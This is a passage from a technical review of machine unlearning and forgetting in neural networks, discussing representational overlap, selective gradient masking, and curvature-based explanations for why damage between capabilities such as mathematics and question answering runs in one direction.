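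Typical knowledge can also return after a method removes it. Zhao and colleagues used a false-label method to unlearn images in groups, starting with the least memorised. Accuracy on that first group fell, then recovered as they unlearned the other groups. The later steps included training on the remaining data, which contained images similar to those in the first group.

Knowledge from pretraining also seems harder to unlearn than knowledge added by fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones that they had taught to two vision-language models. With the same NPO settings, accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within one pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The models had probably seen the real ones more often as well as earlier, so the comparison doesn't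 separate the effects of frequency and timing. It still suggests that tests on invented facts, including the tests in different languages, may make unlearning look easier than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge at no cost by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that

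$$\text{loss on other knowledge}\ \ge\ \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount of forgetting required and the other symbols are positive constants. The right-hand side is above zero only when $\gamma$ is greater than $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, and from there it grows faster than the forgetting itself. The zero-cost option depends on having kept the old weights, so it doesn't show that an unlearning method would find fine-tuned facts easy to separate from others.

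### When more pretraining makes a model more fragile

More training data can protect one fact relative to another and still make the whole model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens started out better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning on conversations it scored about 2% lower than the other on science questions and up to 3% lower on following instructions. They did not see this reversal in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

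Experiments on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, tested the cause. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. With enough noise, the models with the longest pretraining ended up with higher perplexity than the others, so their lower starting perplexity doesn't fully explain the larger increase. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps) produced the same pattern.

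Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of this fragility to the learning rate in pretraining, which developers usually lower towards the end. Small steps let a model settle in sharper regions, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. With step size $\eta$, plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the loss's maximum curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so a smaller $\eta$ permits more curvature. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, though the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

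Forgetting also depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several rates and compared them at the same loss on the new data. Higher rates caused more forgetting and larger changes in the models' internal representations. Two interventions can therefore appear to affect the treated capability equally but harm other capabilities by different amounts, because one used a higher learning rate.

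None of these experiments compares common and rare facts within the same model. Longer pretraining exposes a model to both more often. Even if this makes every fact easier to lose, the model could still lose common facts last.

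## Does overlap in internal representations cause the damage?

Overlap probably causes part of the damage. Many studies have found that damage is greatest to knowledge the model represents most similarly to the target, but such knowledge also tends to share the target's vocabulary and subject matter, which could also explain the damage. A controlled experiment from September 2026 avoided much of this problem by training models on the same data with different degrees of representational overlap, and the models with less overlap suffered less damage. None of this evidence explains why interference would be stronger in one direction than the other.

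### Measuring overlap

One way to measure overlap is to compare the internal signals that two sets of examples produce. Each example becomes a point and each set a cloud of points. Zhao and colleagues define an entanglement score for a retain set $R$ and a forget set $S$ as

$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\phi_i-\mu_R\|^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\|\phi_j-\mu_S\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_S-\mu\|^2\right)},$$

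where $\phi_i$ is the signal for example $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the centres of the two clouds, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the points. The score is high when the clouds are wide and their centres are close together.

Researchers can also list the most active neurons for each capability and calculate the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons with 20 in common have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The result depends on how researchers choose the neurons. For mathematics and question answering, Ding and colleagues found an overlap of 0.515 among the most active neurons but less than 0.19 among the neurons that training changed most.

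Overlap in the weights that store two kinds of knowledge is harder to measure, because researchers don't know where a model stores either of them. Attribution methods estimate the location, but *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing these methods with each other shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store certain knowledge before training it. It also cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that targeting the weights these methods select does not explain the success of editing or unlearning.

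### Why a correlation is not enough

Damage tends to be greatest close to the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a language model's answers changed most on the retained examples nearest to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. After they unlearned the digit 9, accuracy relative to a retrained model fell furthest on the digits whose representations were most similar to those of 9.

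Similar data could cause both the overlap and the damage. For example, a chemistry article may be close to a biology forget set because both discuss proteins. Unlearning the biology then lowers the probability of some words that also appear in the chemistry article. This could happen even if the model used separate components for the two subjects.

Zhao and colleagues varied overlap by choosing forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high entanglement scores. All the methods they tested did worse on highly entangled sets. But the sets contained different images, which may also have differed in how typical they were or how strongly the model had memorised them.

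Other studies kept the original model and changed the unlearning method. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, identified the directions that many representations share and removed them before calculating each update. This preserved more of the model's general performance, as expected if shared representations cause the damage. The evidence is indirect, though, because a new method can also change the size of the updates or how thoroughly the model forgets.

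The damage also depends on which labels the method trains the model to give the forgotten examples. Some methods assign random labels. Dolgova and Stich instead used the predictions of a small model trained only on similar retained images. This brought the unlearned model much closer to a retrained one, especially on images near the forget set. The overlap in the original model was the same whichever labels were used, so overlap alone does not determine the amount of damage.

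Overlap can accompany less disruption. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) primed models with one language and tested their grammar in another. Accuracy changed least in the areas of grammar where the primed and unprimed models used mostly the same neurons. But this measure compares two states of a model on one task, so high overlap may simply mean that priming changed little.

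Lesions provide more direct evidence that shared neurons matter while a model is running. In experiments by Han and colleagues, language neurons overlapped least with those for other domains, at 1%, and lesioning them did the least damage to other domains. Physical reasoning neurons overlapped most, at 4.7%, and lesioning them did the most damage. Part of this result follows from the design, since lesioning one domain's neurons also lesions any that it shares with another domain.

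### Controlling where a model learns

Testing the effect of overlap directly requires models that are trained on the same data but differ in overlap. Gradient routing makes this possible by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it on a 303-million-parameter language model. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients to all but one dimension of the model's internal signal in most of its layers. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words there, an effect they call absorption.

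Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It blocks updates to the weights themselves, whereas the earlier version blocked gradients passing through the network's activations. The older approach also altered the gradients reaching other weights, and let some of the target knowledge into weights that were supposed to exclude it. To isolate biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, selective gradient masking works as follows:

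1. In every layer, the researchers reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.
2. When the model reads a biology article, it uses all its weights to predict the text. The training program calculates the gradients as usual, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the biology part. Only the biology part learns from the article.
3. For a random 10% of the other articles, the program switches the biology part off while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the model therefore learns to work without it.
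4. The remaining 90% of the other articles train the whole model in the usual way.

Shilov and colleagues designed the method for removing knowledge. After training, they set the biology weights to zero. At any given level of performance on other subjects, this removed more biology than leaving the biology articles out of training. Articles on other subjects can contain biology too, and absorption directs much of what the model learns from it into the biology part. The model needed 350 steps of further training to regain the removed knowledge, compared with 50 after RMU. Reaching the same general performance took the equivalent of about 5% more computing.

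### The controlled experiment

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used selective gradient masking to control overlap. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, about 3.7 billion tokens in total. One model had only ordinary training, and the others had masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training steps, or for all of them. Mixing masked and ordinary steps throughout training would have made small differences in overlap hard to produce, because absorption can separate subjects even when masking is rare. The researchers left the biology weights in place after training.

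They measured overlap in the models' final-layer representations with the score from Zhao and colleagues and two measures of the distance between clouds of points. By all three measures, biology became more separate as masking increased, with the largest change between the 40% and 60% models.

Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from each model with three methods, none of which used information about the masking. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while continuing to train on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation also trains on the retain set, but pushes the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. To compare equal amounts of unlearning, they measured the damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

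| Unlearning method | Damage to other subjects without masking, compared with the most separated models | How consistent was the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | Models with at least 60% masking did better than those with 40% or less |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much | The models' results were close, and their standard errors overlapped |
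| RMU | About 4 times as much | The model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the strongest. RMU's fourfold difference is between very small losses, since RMU did roughly a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence regularisation.

Wybitul and colleagues also tested medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are close to biology and were not in the retain set. With weighted gradient ascent, the model without masking again lost about four times as much as the most separated models. Weight divergence regularisation produced the expected order, but with overlapping errors. RMU produced no clear order, and the researchers think this is because its effects on these subjects were too small to distinguish the models.

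This is the best evidence that overlap causes collateral damage, because neither the data nor the unlearning methods can explain the differences between models. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Masking changed the training procedure and may have changed other properties of the models.

Masking could also have reduced the damage in at least two other ways. It concentrates biology in a small, known set of weights, so unlearning may have changed fewer of the weights that other subjects need. Sharing weights is also a form of entanglement, but in the parameters rather than in the final-layer signals that the researchers measured. Masking also trains the rest of the model to work with the biology part switched off, which could make it more resistant to damage in that part, regardless of overlap. A useful control would apply the same masking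 to a random set of articles before unlearning biology. If the damage still fell, separating biology from other subjects could not be the whole explanation.

The researchers repeated the unlearning with five random seeds but trained only one model at each level of masking. The models are also far smaller than current ones, so the fourfold difference may not apply to a frontier model.

### Connected facts inside the forget set

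Entanglement can also affect which of the targeted facts survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on facts about Harry Potter and US senators. They measured entanglement in the source texts rather than inside the models. For each subject, they built a graph linking people, places and events that the texts mention together. A prompt scored higher if it named more of these, especially ones close to the main characters or most prominent senators.

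The table shows how this score correlated with factual recall. One method, WHP, trains the model to give generic answers. The other combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set.

| Model | Correlation between entanglement and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

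Well-connected facts were easier to recall before unlearning but the least likely to survive gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. A simpler explanation is that a character with many connections probably appears in more of the forget set, so gradient ascent is applied more often to facts about that character. This might also be why the result differs from Krishnan and colleagues' finding that frequent facts survived gradient ascent better.

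Shah and colleagues tried to establish cause by rewording prompts to raise or lower their entanglement scores without changing the question.

| Change to the prompt | Recall after WHP | Recall after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

The changes match the correlations, but they show the effect of wording, not of overlap inside the model. Replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill raises the score but also gives the model a hint. Results for prompts that appealed to authority conflict with the pattern. These prompts had higher average scores than direct questions, yet after gradient ascent they produced more correct answers in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The study measured only the facts the researchers wanted to remove, so it provides no direct evidence about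 collateral damage.

### Related concepts learned together

Overlap may also make it harder for a model to learn related concepts at the same time. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took real concepts and their properties from a knowledge graph and gave them invented names, so that the models could not already know them. They trained models on each target concept alongside its 100 most similar concepts, 100 moderately similar ones or the 100 least similar, then measured the probability the models gave to correct facts about the target.

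| Model | With most similar concepts, % | With moderately similar concepts, % | With least similar concepts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 57.5 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 84.6 | 88.9 |

Shared words in the descriptions of similar concepts were not the source of the interference between them in GPT-2 Large. Yao and colleagues tested this by choosing companion concepts whose facts shared no object words with the target's. If the target were a dog that "can run", no companion's facts could end in "run". They also matched the types of relation across the groups. The probability was still 11.6 points lower with similar concepts than with dissimilar ones, and 79% of the targets showed the effect. Allowing shared words slightly improved learning, by 2.2 points.

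The researchers extracted a circuit for each concept, meaning a set of connections that preserves at least 70% of the model's performance on that concept. Circuits for similar concepts shared more connections. This fits the overlap explanation, but the experiment varied the similarity of the concepts rather than the overlap of their circuits, so some other effect of similarity could be causing the damage.

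The interference also partly reflects slower learning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the original test produced a gap of only 1.6 points between the most and least similar groups. The larger gap in the table appeared when Yao and colleagues used only 20 companions and repeated their examples to keep the amount of training the same. Even then, the gap was widest midway through training and narrowed later. A larger model may therefore learn similar concepts more slowly without ending up much worse at them.

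### A limit on clean erasure?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that overlap makes some damage unavoidable in image generators. They treat each concept as a region of possible internal signals. The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Under their assumptions, the average shift $\gamma$ in the signals for other concepts must satisfy

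$$\gamma\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and $L$ limits how fast the generated images can change as the signals change. Perfect erasure means $\varepsilon=0$, so if $\kappa$ is above zero, other concepts must change too.

The theorem's assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. One assumption is that successful erasure moves every signal in the target's region by some minimum amount. If a prompt for a donkey produces a signal inside the horse region, that signal must move too. An eraser that could use other information in the network to tell donkey prompts from horse prompts would violate the assumption and might avoid the damage.

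Wang and colleagues tested thirteen current methods for erasing the concept of a dog, bear, horse, cat or castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, no method scored both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on preserving similar concepts. The next table shows the results for STEREO, a particularly thorough method. A preservation score of 100 means the edited model matches the original.

| Concept erased | Estimated overlap $\kappa$ | Preservation of similar concepts | Average shift in their signals |
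|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 257.0 |

The shift in the signals was almost proportional to the estimated overlap, but damage to the images was not. Overlap was nearly three times as high for cats as for castles, but preservation was only slightly lower for cats. Castles were also the only original target that wasn't an animal. When Wang and colleagues added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, preservation averaged over four methods still fell as overlap rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. The correlations within each method ranged from −0.2 to −0.7, and none was statistically significant.

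A newer image generator, SDXL, showed the same order for three concepts and one method. Erasure also harmed similar concepts much more than unrelated ones in FLUX, which has a different architecture, but the researchers could not measure overlap reliably there. They did not vary overlap while keeping the concept fixed in any of these models, so the evidence that overlap causes damage in image generators is correlational.

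### The missing direction

Like other measures of similarity, the entanglement score and the Jaccard overlap are the same in both directions. They can help explain how much damage occurs, but not why changing one capability harms another more than the reverse.

Dolgova and Stich's theory shows where a direction could come from. For gradient ascent on one example in linear regression, they proved that the expected damage to another example, relative to retraining, is approximately

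$$(x_f\cdot x_q)^2\,c(x_f)\,\sigma^2,$$

where $x_f$ represents the forgotten example, $x_q$ represents the other one and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data. The squared overlap is the same if the examples swap places. The factor $c(x_f)$ also depends on the unlearning settings, but not on the example that suffers the damage. With the same settings, any asymmetry therefore comes from a general property of the forgotten example, like the length of a key in knowledge editing.

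Yao and colleagues found that learning what things are like and what they can do helped a model learn categories, such as that a dog is an animal, much more than the reverse. Circuit overlap alone can't explain this difference.

The coefficient $\kappa$ is an exception, because it divides the shared region by the size of the target's region. Suppose concept A occupies 10 units, B occupies 40 and they share 8. The coefficient is 0.8 when A is the target and 0.2 when B is, which suggests that erasing A should damage B more than erasing B damages A. But if each concept's signals are spread evenly over its region, erasing A disturbs only a fifth of B's signals, while erasing B disturbs four fifths of A's. Dividing the same overlap by the size of the bystander's region instead reverses the predicted direction.

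## How can shared structure cause damage in only one direction?

Two capabilities that share weights can damage each other unequally, because the damage to one depends on how sensitive it is to the particular weight changes made when targeting the other. For example, removing a prerequisite skill changes weights that the dependent skill also needs, but removing the dependent skill may change weights that only it uses. The mathematics is simple, and experiments on small networks support part of it. The evidence from language models is weaker because the most detailed study measured sensitivity in only one of the two directions.

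### Small steps are symmetric

Suppose training on B changes the weights by a small vector $\delta$. The loss on A then changes by

$$\Delta L_A\approx g_A\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_A\,\delta,$$

where $g_A$ is the gradient of A's loss and $H_A$ is its Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. One plain gradient step on B sets $\delta=-\eta g_B$. The curvature term then contains $\eta^2$, so for a small step only the slope term matters. It is $-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$ for both B→A and A→B, but equal side effects can come from unequal doses. The step on B lowers B's own loss by $\eta\|g_B\|^2$, and the step on A lowers A's by $\eta\|g_A\|^2$. If A's gradient is twice as long as B's, the step on A improves its target four times as much for the same side effect, so B→A is four times as large as A→B per unit of dose. The leak between edited facts follows the same pattern, with the length of the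 key in place of the length of the gradient.

Most training also departs from plain gradient steps. Some procedures rescale every update to a fixed length $s$, which changes the two effects to

$$\text{B→A}:\ -s\,\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|},\qquad \text{A→B}:\ -s\,\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|}.$$

With the same gradients as before, B→A is now twice A→B even without a correction for dose.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. Its first step moves every weight by almost the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradient. As a result, training on one capability can help a second while training on the second harms the first. Suppose the loss gradients for capabilities A and B are $g_A=(3,1)$ and $g_B=(1,-2)$. Their dot product is 1, so a plain gradient step on either capability helps both.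 With step size $\eta$, a sign-only step on B moves the weights by $-\eta(1,-1)$ and lowers A's loss by $2\eta$. A sign-only step on A moves them by $-\eta(1,1)$ and raises B's loss by $\eta$.

Unequal training length can also make the effects differ. An experimenter can match the number of steps and the optimiser, but not the curvature of the two losses.

### Curvature near a minimum

Once a model has learned A well, its weights are near a minimum of A's loss and $g_A$ is close to zero. The slope term then nearly vanishes for any update, leaving $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_A\delta$. This term can't be negative at a minimum, so a small update can harm A or leave it unchanged, but can't improve it. B→A then depends on A's curvature along the update for B, and A→B depends on B's curvature along the update for A. These involve different matrices and updates, so they need not be equal.

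A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how the damage can run in one direction only. Let

$$L_A=\tfrac12(x^2+9y^2),\qquad L_B=\tfrac12x^2 .$$

Both losses are zero when $x$ and $y$ are zero. Suppose a developer wants to remove A by raising its loss by 0.5 with the smallest possible weight change. A's loss is nine times as curved along $y$ as along $x$, so the smallest change moves $y$ by $\tfrac13$, which leaves B's loss unchanged. Raising B's loss by 0.5 requires moving $x$ by 1, which also raises A's loss by 0.5. At equal doses, B→A is therefore 0.5 and A→B is zero.

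B acts here as a prerequisite for A, as algebra does for calculus. Whatever damages B also damages A, but A also depends on something besides B, which the developer can remove while leaving B intact.

General fragility can't explain this one-way damage. Suppose we add a third capability C with the loss $\tfrac12z^2$, where $z$ is a separate weight. Removing C doesn't harm A or B, and removing A or B doesn't harm C. The differences around the triangle of A, B and C then add up to −0.5, whereas they would add up to zero if general effects were the whole explanation.

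But a prerequisite doesn't always produce one-way damage. If the 9 in A's loss were $\tfrac14$, the smallest change that removed A would be along $x$ and would raise B's loss by 0.5, so the damage would be equal in both directions. The asymmetry requires A's loss to be more sensitive to changes in the part that only A uses than to changes in the part it shares with B. This may be one reason why removing a general concept doesn't reliably do more damage than removing a specific one.

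The unlearning method must also take something like the shortest path. Gradient ascent does so in the original example because A's loss rises fastest along $y$. Starting from $x=y=0.1$, it raises A's loss by 0.5 and B's by only about 0.002. A method that pushed the weights in a random direction would usually harm B more.

*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured the slope and curvature terms in small networks that learned one image-classification task and then another. In three settings, the networks reached 97–99% accuracy on the first task, and its remaining gradient was only 2–7% as long as the new task's gradient. When forgetting was slow, the curvature term, measured early in the second task, had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.87 with the eventual forgetting, while the slope term's correlation was 0.04 or less.

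A fourth network, which reached only 78% on the first task, gave a different result. The first task's leftover gradient was 94% as long as the new task's gradient, and slope accounted for 57% of the estimated damage. This fits the theory, since a network that has only partly learned a task is not near that task's minimum. Kwapong ran every pair of tasks in both orders but did not test whether curvature explained the difference between the two directions.

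How much an update damages a capability depends on the curvature of the loss along that update, not on its overall curvature. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models pretrained with methods that favour flatter minima forget less when they learn new data. It also points out that these methods can lower the total curvature without lowering it in the direction of fine-tuning.

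### Training order

Curvature also explains why the order of training can matter. After one plain step on A, the gradient of B's loss is no longer $g_B$ but approximately $g_B-\eta H_Bg_A$, because the weights have moved. A step on B from there ends at

$$\theta_{AB}\approx\theta-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Bg_A .$$

Swapping A and B gives the endpoint for the other order. As Sweeney (2026) shows in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, the difference between them is

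$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\left(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B\right).$$

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested this formula on nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. When they computed the prediction and ran the steps on the same data, the median ratio of the measured difference to the predicted one was 1.002. The step size at which the order of the steps began to matter varied by a factor of about 1,000 across models and pairs of tasks. For more than a third of the combinations, order began to matter at steps small enough that slope alone still predicted the effect of a single update. The formula applies only to plain gradient steps. With momentum or a variant of Adam, which carry over information from earlier steps, the order of the steps can matter even at first order.

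Interference can be asymmetric even when the order of the steps doesn't matter. In the example with two weights, removing B harms A but removing A leaves B intact. One step on each capability still ends at the same weights in either order, because $H_Bg_A$ and $H_Ag_B$ are both $(x,0)$.

The formula also becomes less accurate as training gets longer. Sweeney used it to predict which order of training on two instruction datasets would give the lower loss on a third. The prediction was right 98.1% of the time with one step on each dataset and 73.1% with twenty. Reinforcement learning on a language model typically takes hundreds of steps.

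### Mathematics and question answering

Ding and colleagues found the one-way loss between mathematics and question answering in training runs of that length. They trained a Qwen3 model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, using 5,120 examples of each. The table shows the model's scores after each stage.

| Test | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After writing |
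|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| Mathematics | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Question answering | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Writing | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

The mathematics score fell 8.8 points after the mathematics training stage, with 6.6 of those points lost during question-answering training. In a separate run with the order reversed, the question-answering score fell only 0.3 points.

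The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. The mathematics stage in the reversed run lasted 675 steps, compared with 300 for the question-answering stage in the main run. It also raised mathematics by 10 points, while the question-answering stage raised question answering by 1.8. The mathematics stage still did less damage, so correcting for the amount of training would make the asymmetry larger.

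A more serious problem with the tests is that the mathematics score could fall much further. Training on mathematics had raised it by 23 points over the original model, while training on question answering had raised the question-answering score by only 2.7. Question-answering training undid 28% of the gain in mathematics, and mathematics training undid 12% of the gain in question answering. That 12% is about ten questions out of 3,344, which is well within sampling error. The raw scores show a large asymmetry, but they can't establish that the model kept proportionally more of what it had learned about question answering.

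The effect on mathematics varied with the training that followed. When creative writing came directly after mathematics, the mathematics score rose slightly, from 66.84 to 67.16. However, the writing stage lasted only 120 steps, and a similar stage in the main sequence lowered the mathematics score by 2.2 points.

The effect of question-answering training also depended on the model's earlier training. It raised the original model's mathematics score from 43.19 to 55.31, but lowered the score of the model that had already trained on code and mathematics. The slope and curvature terms would predict this. The original model was far from a minimum of the mathematics loss, so an update for question answering could reduce that loss. After mathematics training there was little slope left, and a similar update could increase the loss through curvature. But it may also be that any reinforcement learning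 teaches the original model useful general habits, such as reasoning at length, and that a model that has already learned them has nothing more to gain.

### Where the two skills meet

Ding and colleagues looked for the source of the damage inside the model and found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly at right angles when they trained on all four subjects together. This doesn't rule out interference, because the overall dot product is a sum over billions of weights. Opposition in some layers can cancel agreement in others, and the sum contains no information about curvature.

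Training on any one subject left between 77% and 89% of the weights almost unchanged, moving them by less than one ten-millionth. Mathematics and question-answering training mostly changed different neurons, but the two subjects shared many of their most active neurons, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.515. Creative writing shared fewer with the other subjects, with overlaps of 0.263 to 0.296. Question-answering training could therefore have damaged mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics uses, even if mathematics training had hardly changed them.

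Some neurons changed a lot for both subjects in a pair. For code and mathematics, the changes to these neurons mostly pointed the same way, and training on code improved mathematics. For mathematics and question answering, the changes pointed in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and similar ones in layers 14 to 21. These comparisons may help to locate the damage but, like other measures of overlap, can't explain why it occurs in only one direction.

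Ding and colleagues instead attribute the asymmetry to curvature. They use an exact version of the formula for the change in loss, which holds for large updates as well as small ones:

$$\Delta L_A=g_A\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\bar H_A\,\delta,\qquad \bar H_A=2\int_0^1(1-s)\,H_A(\theta_A+s\delta)\,ds .$$

The matrix $\bar H_A$ averages the curvature of A's loss along the straight line from the weights before training on B, $\theta_A$, to the weights after it, with more emphasis on the start. One proposed explanation is that question-answering updates move the model in directions that mathematics is sensitive to, while mathematics updates mostly avoid the directions that question answering is sensitive to.

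### Testing the curvature account

Ding and colleagues tested their account in three ways. They first retrained the final model on mathematics for 135 steps. Its mathematics score rose from 57.66 to 66.04, almost the level it had reached before. Code and question answering improved slightly, and writing fell by 0.6 points.

This quick recovery suggests that the model still had most of its mathematical ability but had stopped using it effectively. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because although the theory predicts fast recovery along sharply curved directions, a change in how the model tends to answer could be just as easy to reverse.

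Next, they reversed part of the weight change from question-answering training, without any retraining. They did this in neurons that were active in both subjects and that question-answering training had changed a lot, in ways that opposed the changes from mathematics training. A larger version also included parts of the attention layers.

| Weights reversed | Share of units | Mathematics loss recovered | Change in question answering |
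|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.3% | −6.3% | +0.01 points |
| Selected neurons | 1.3% | 20.4% | −0.06 points |
| Selected neurons and attention units | 9.8% | 57.4% | −0.13 points |

This is stronger evidence, because undoing a small part of the update restores much of the mathematics score with little loss in question answering. However, Ding and colleagues report no random control for the larger reversal, so it isn't clear how much of the 57.4% came from choosing the right units. Opposing changes may not have been essential either, since choosing neurons only by how active they were in both subjects also recovered 20.4%, provided that the number from each layer stayed the same. The choice of layers may therefore have mattered more than the choice of neurons within them.

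The last test measured the curvature of the mathematics objective along the larger reversed update. Just before question-answering training, the curvature was 4.5 and 7.4 times as high as along two comparable updates to randomly chosen units. After 150 steps, the ratios were 1.3 and 2.2. By step 300, the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along the reversed update had become negative but was still positive along the other two.

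These measurements show that the selected direction was unusually sensitive at the start, but not that curvature caused the loss. Showing that would require the average curvature along the whole path, and four checkpoints are too few to estimate it when even the sign changes between them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this average. Their theoretical prediction of fast recovery also assumes plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, whereas the experiment used an adaptive optimiser and reinforcement learning, where the objective shifts as the model changes.

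Ding and colleagues measured how sensitive mathematics was to the question-answering update, but not how sensitive question answering was to the mathematics update. If both sensitivities were equally high, curvature could explain the damage to mathematics but not why question answering was undamaged.

A second model gives limited support. After mathematics training, Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 48.14 on mathematics. Training on question answering lowered this to 47.56, and 45 steps of retraining raised it to 48.76. The loss was less than a tenth of that in the Qwen model, even though the question-answering score rose by 6 points. The experiment doesn't test the asymmetry because it didn't include a run in the reverse order. Like the Qwen results, these scores come from a single run.

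### Two routes to the same musical knowledge

A study of music shows that even a consistent asymmetry can be hard to explain. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept both sound and text about a piece's genre, mood or instruments. The model was given either a clip or a written description of it, and the right answer was the same for both. The researchers first trained the models on both routes, then trained them on false answers, again through both. For 500 other questions, they then measured the drop in similarity between the models' answers and the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

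| Model | Loss when listening | Loss when reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.235 | 0.289 | 0.054 |
| SALMONN | 0.232 | 0.276 | 0.044 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.242 | 0.271 | 0.029 |

Every model lost more when it read the description. The gap was nearly the same in two more runs of Qwen2-Audio with different random seeds, and it remained after a correction for how much each route had gained from the initial training. Liu and colleagues then tested five possible explanations on Qwen2-Audio.

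| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training overwrites the text answers directly | Train on false answers to audio questions only | Gap of 0.032 |
| The component that converts audio for the language model protects it | Add random noise to that component | Gap of 0.055 to 0.059 |
| False answers harm text more | Train on correctly labelled emotions in speech or transcripts instead | Gap of 0.050 to 0.058 |
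| Audio passes through more processing | Convert the text to speech, or add a layer for text | Loss changed by 0.010 or less |
| Text and audio training change different layers | Freeze early or later layers | Gap of 0.057 to 0.064 |

None of the five explains the whole gap. Mixing in examples of the original answers reduced forgetting through both routes but left the gap at 0.051 to 0.062. Liu and colleagues conclude by elimination that the form of the input is probably the main cause, but they did not measure curvature.

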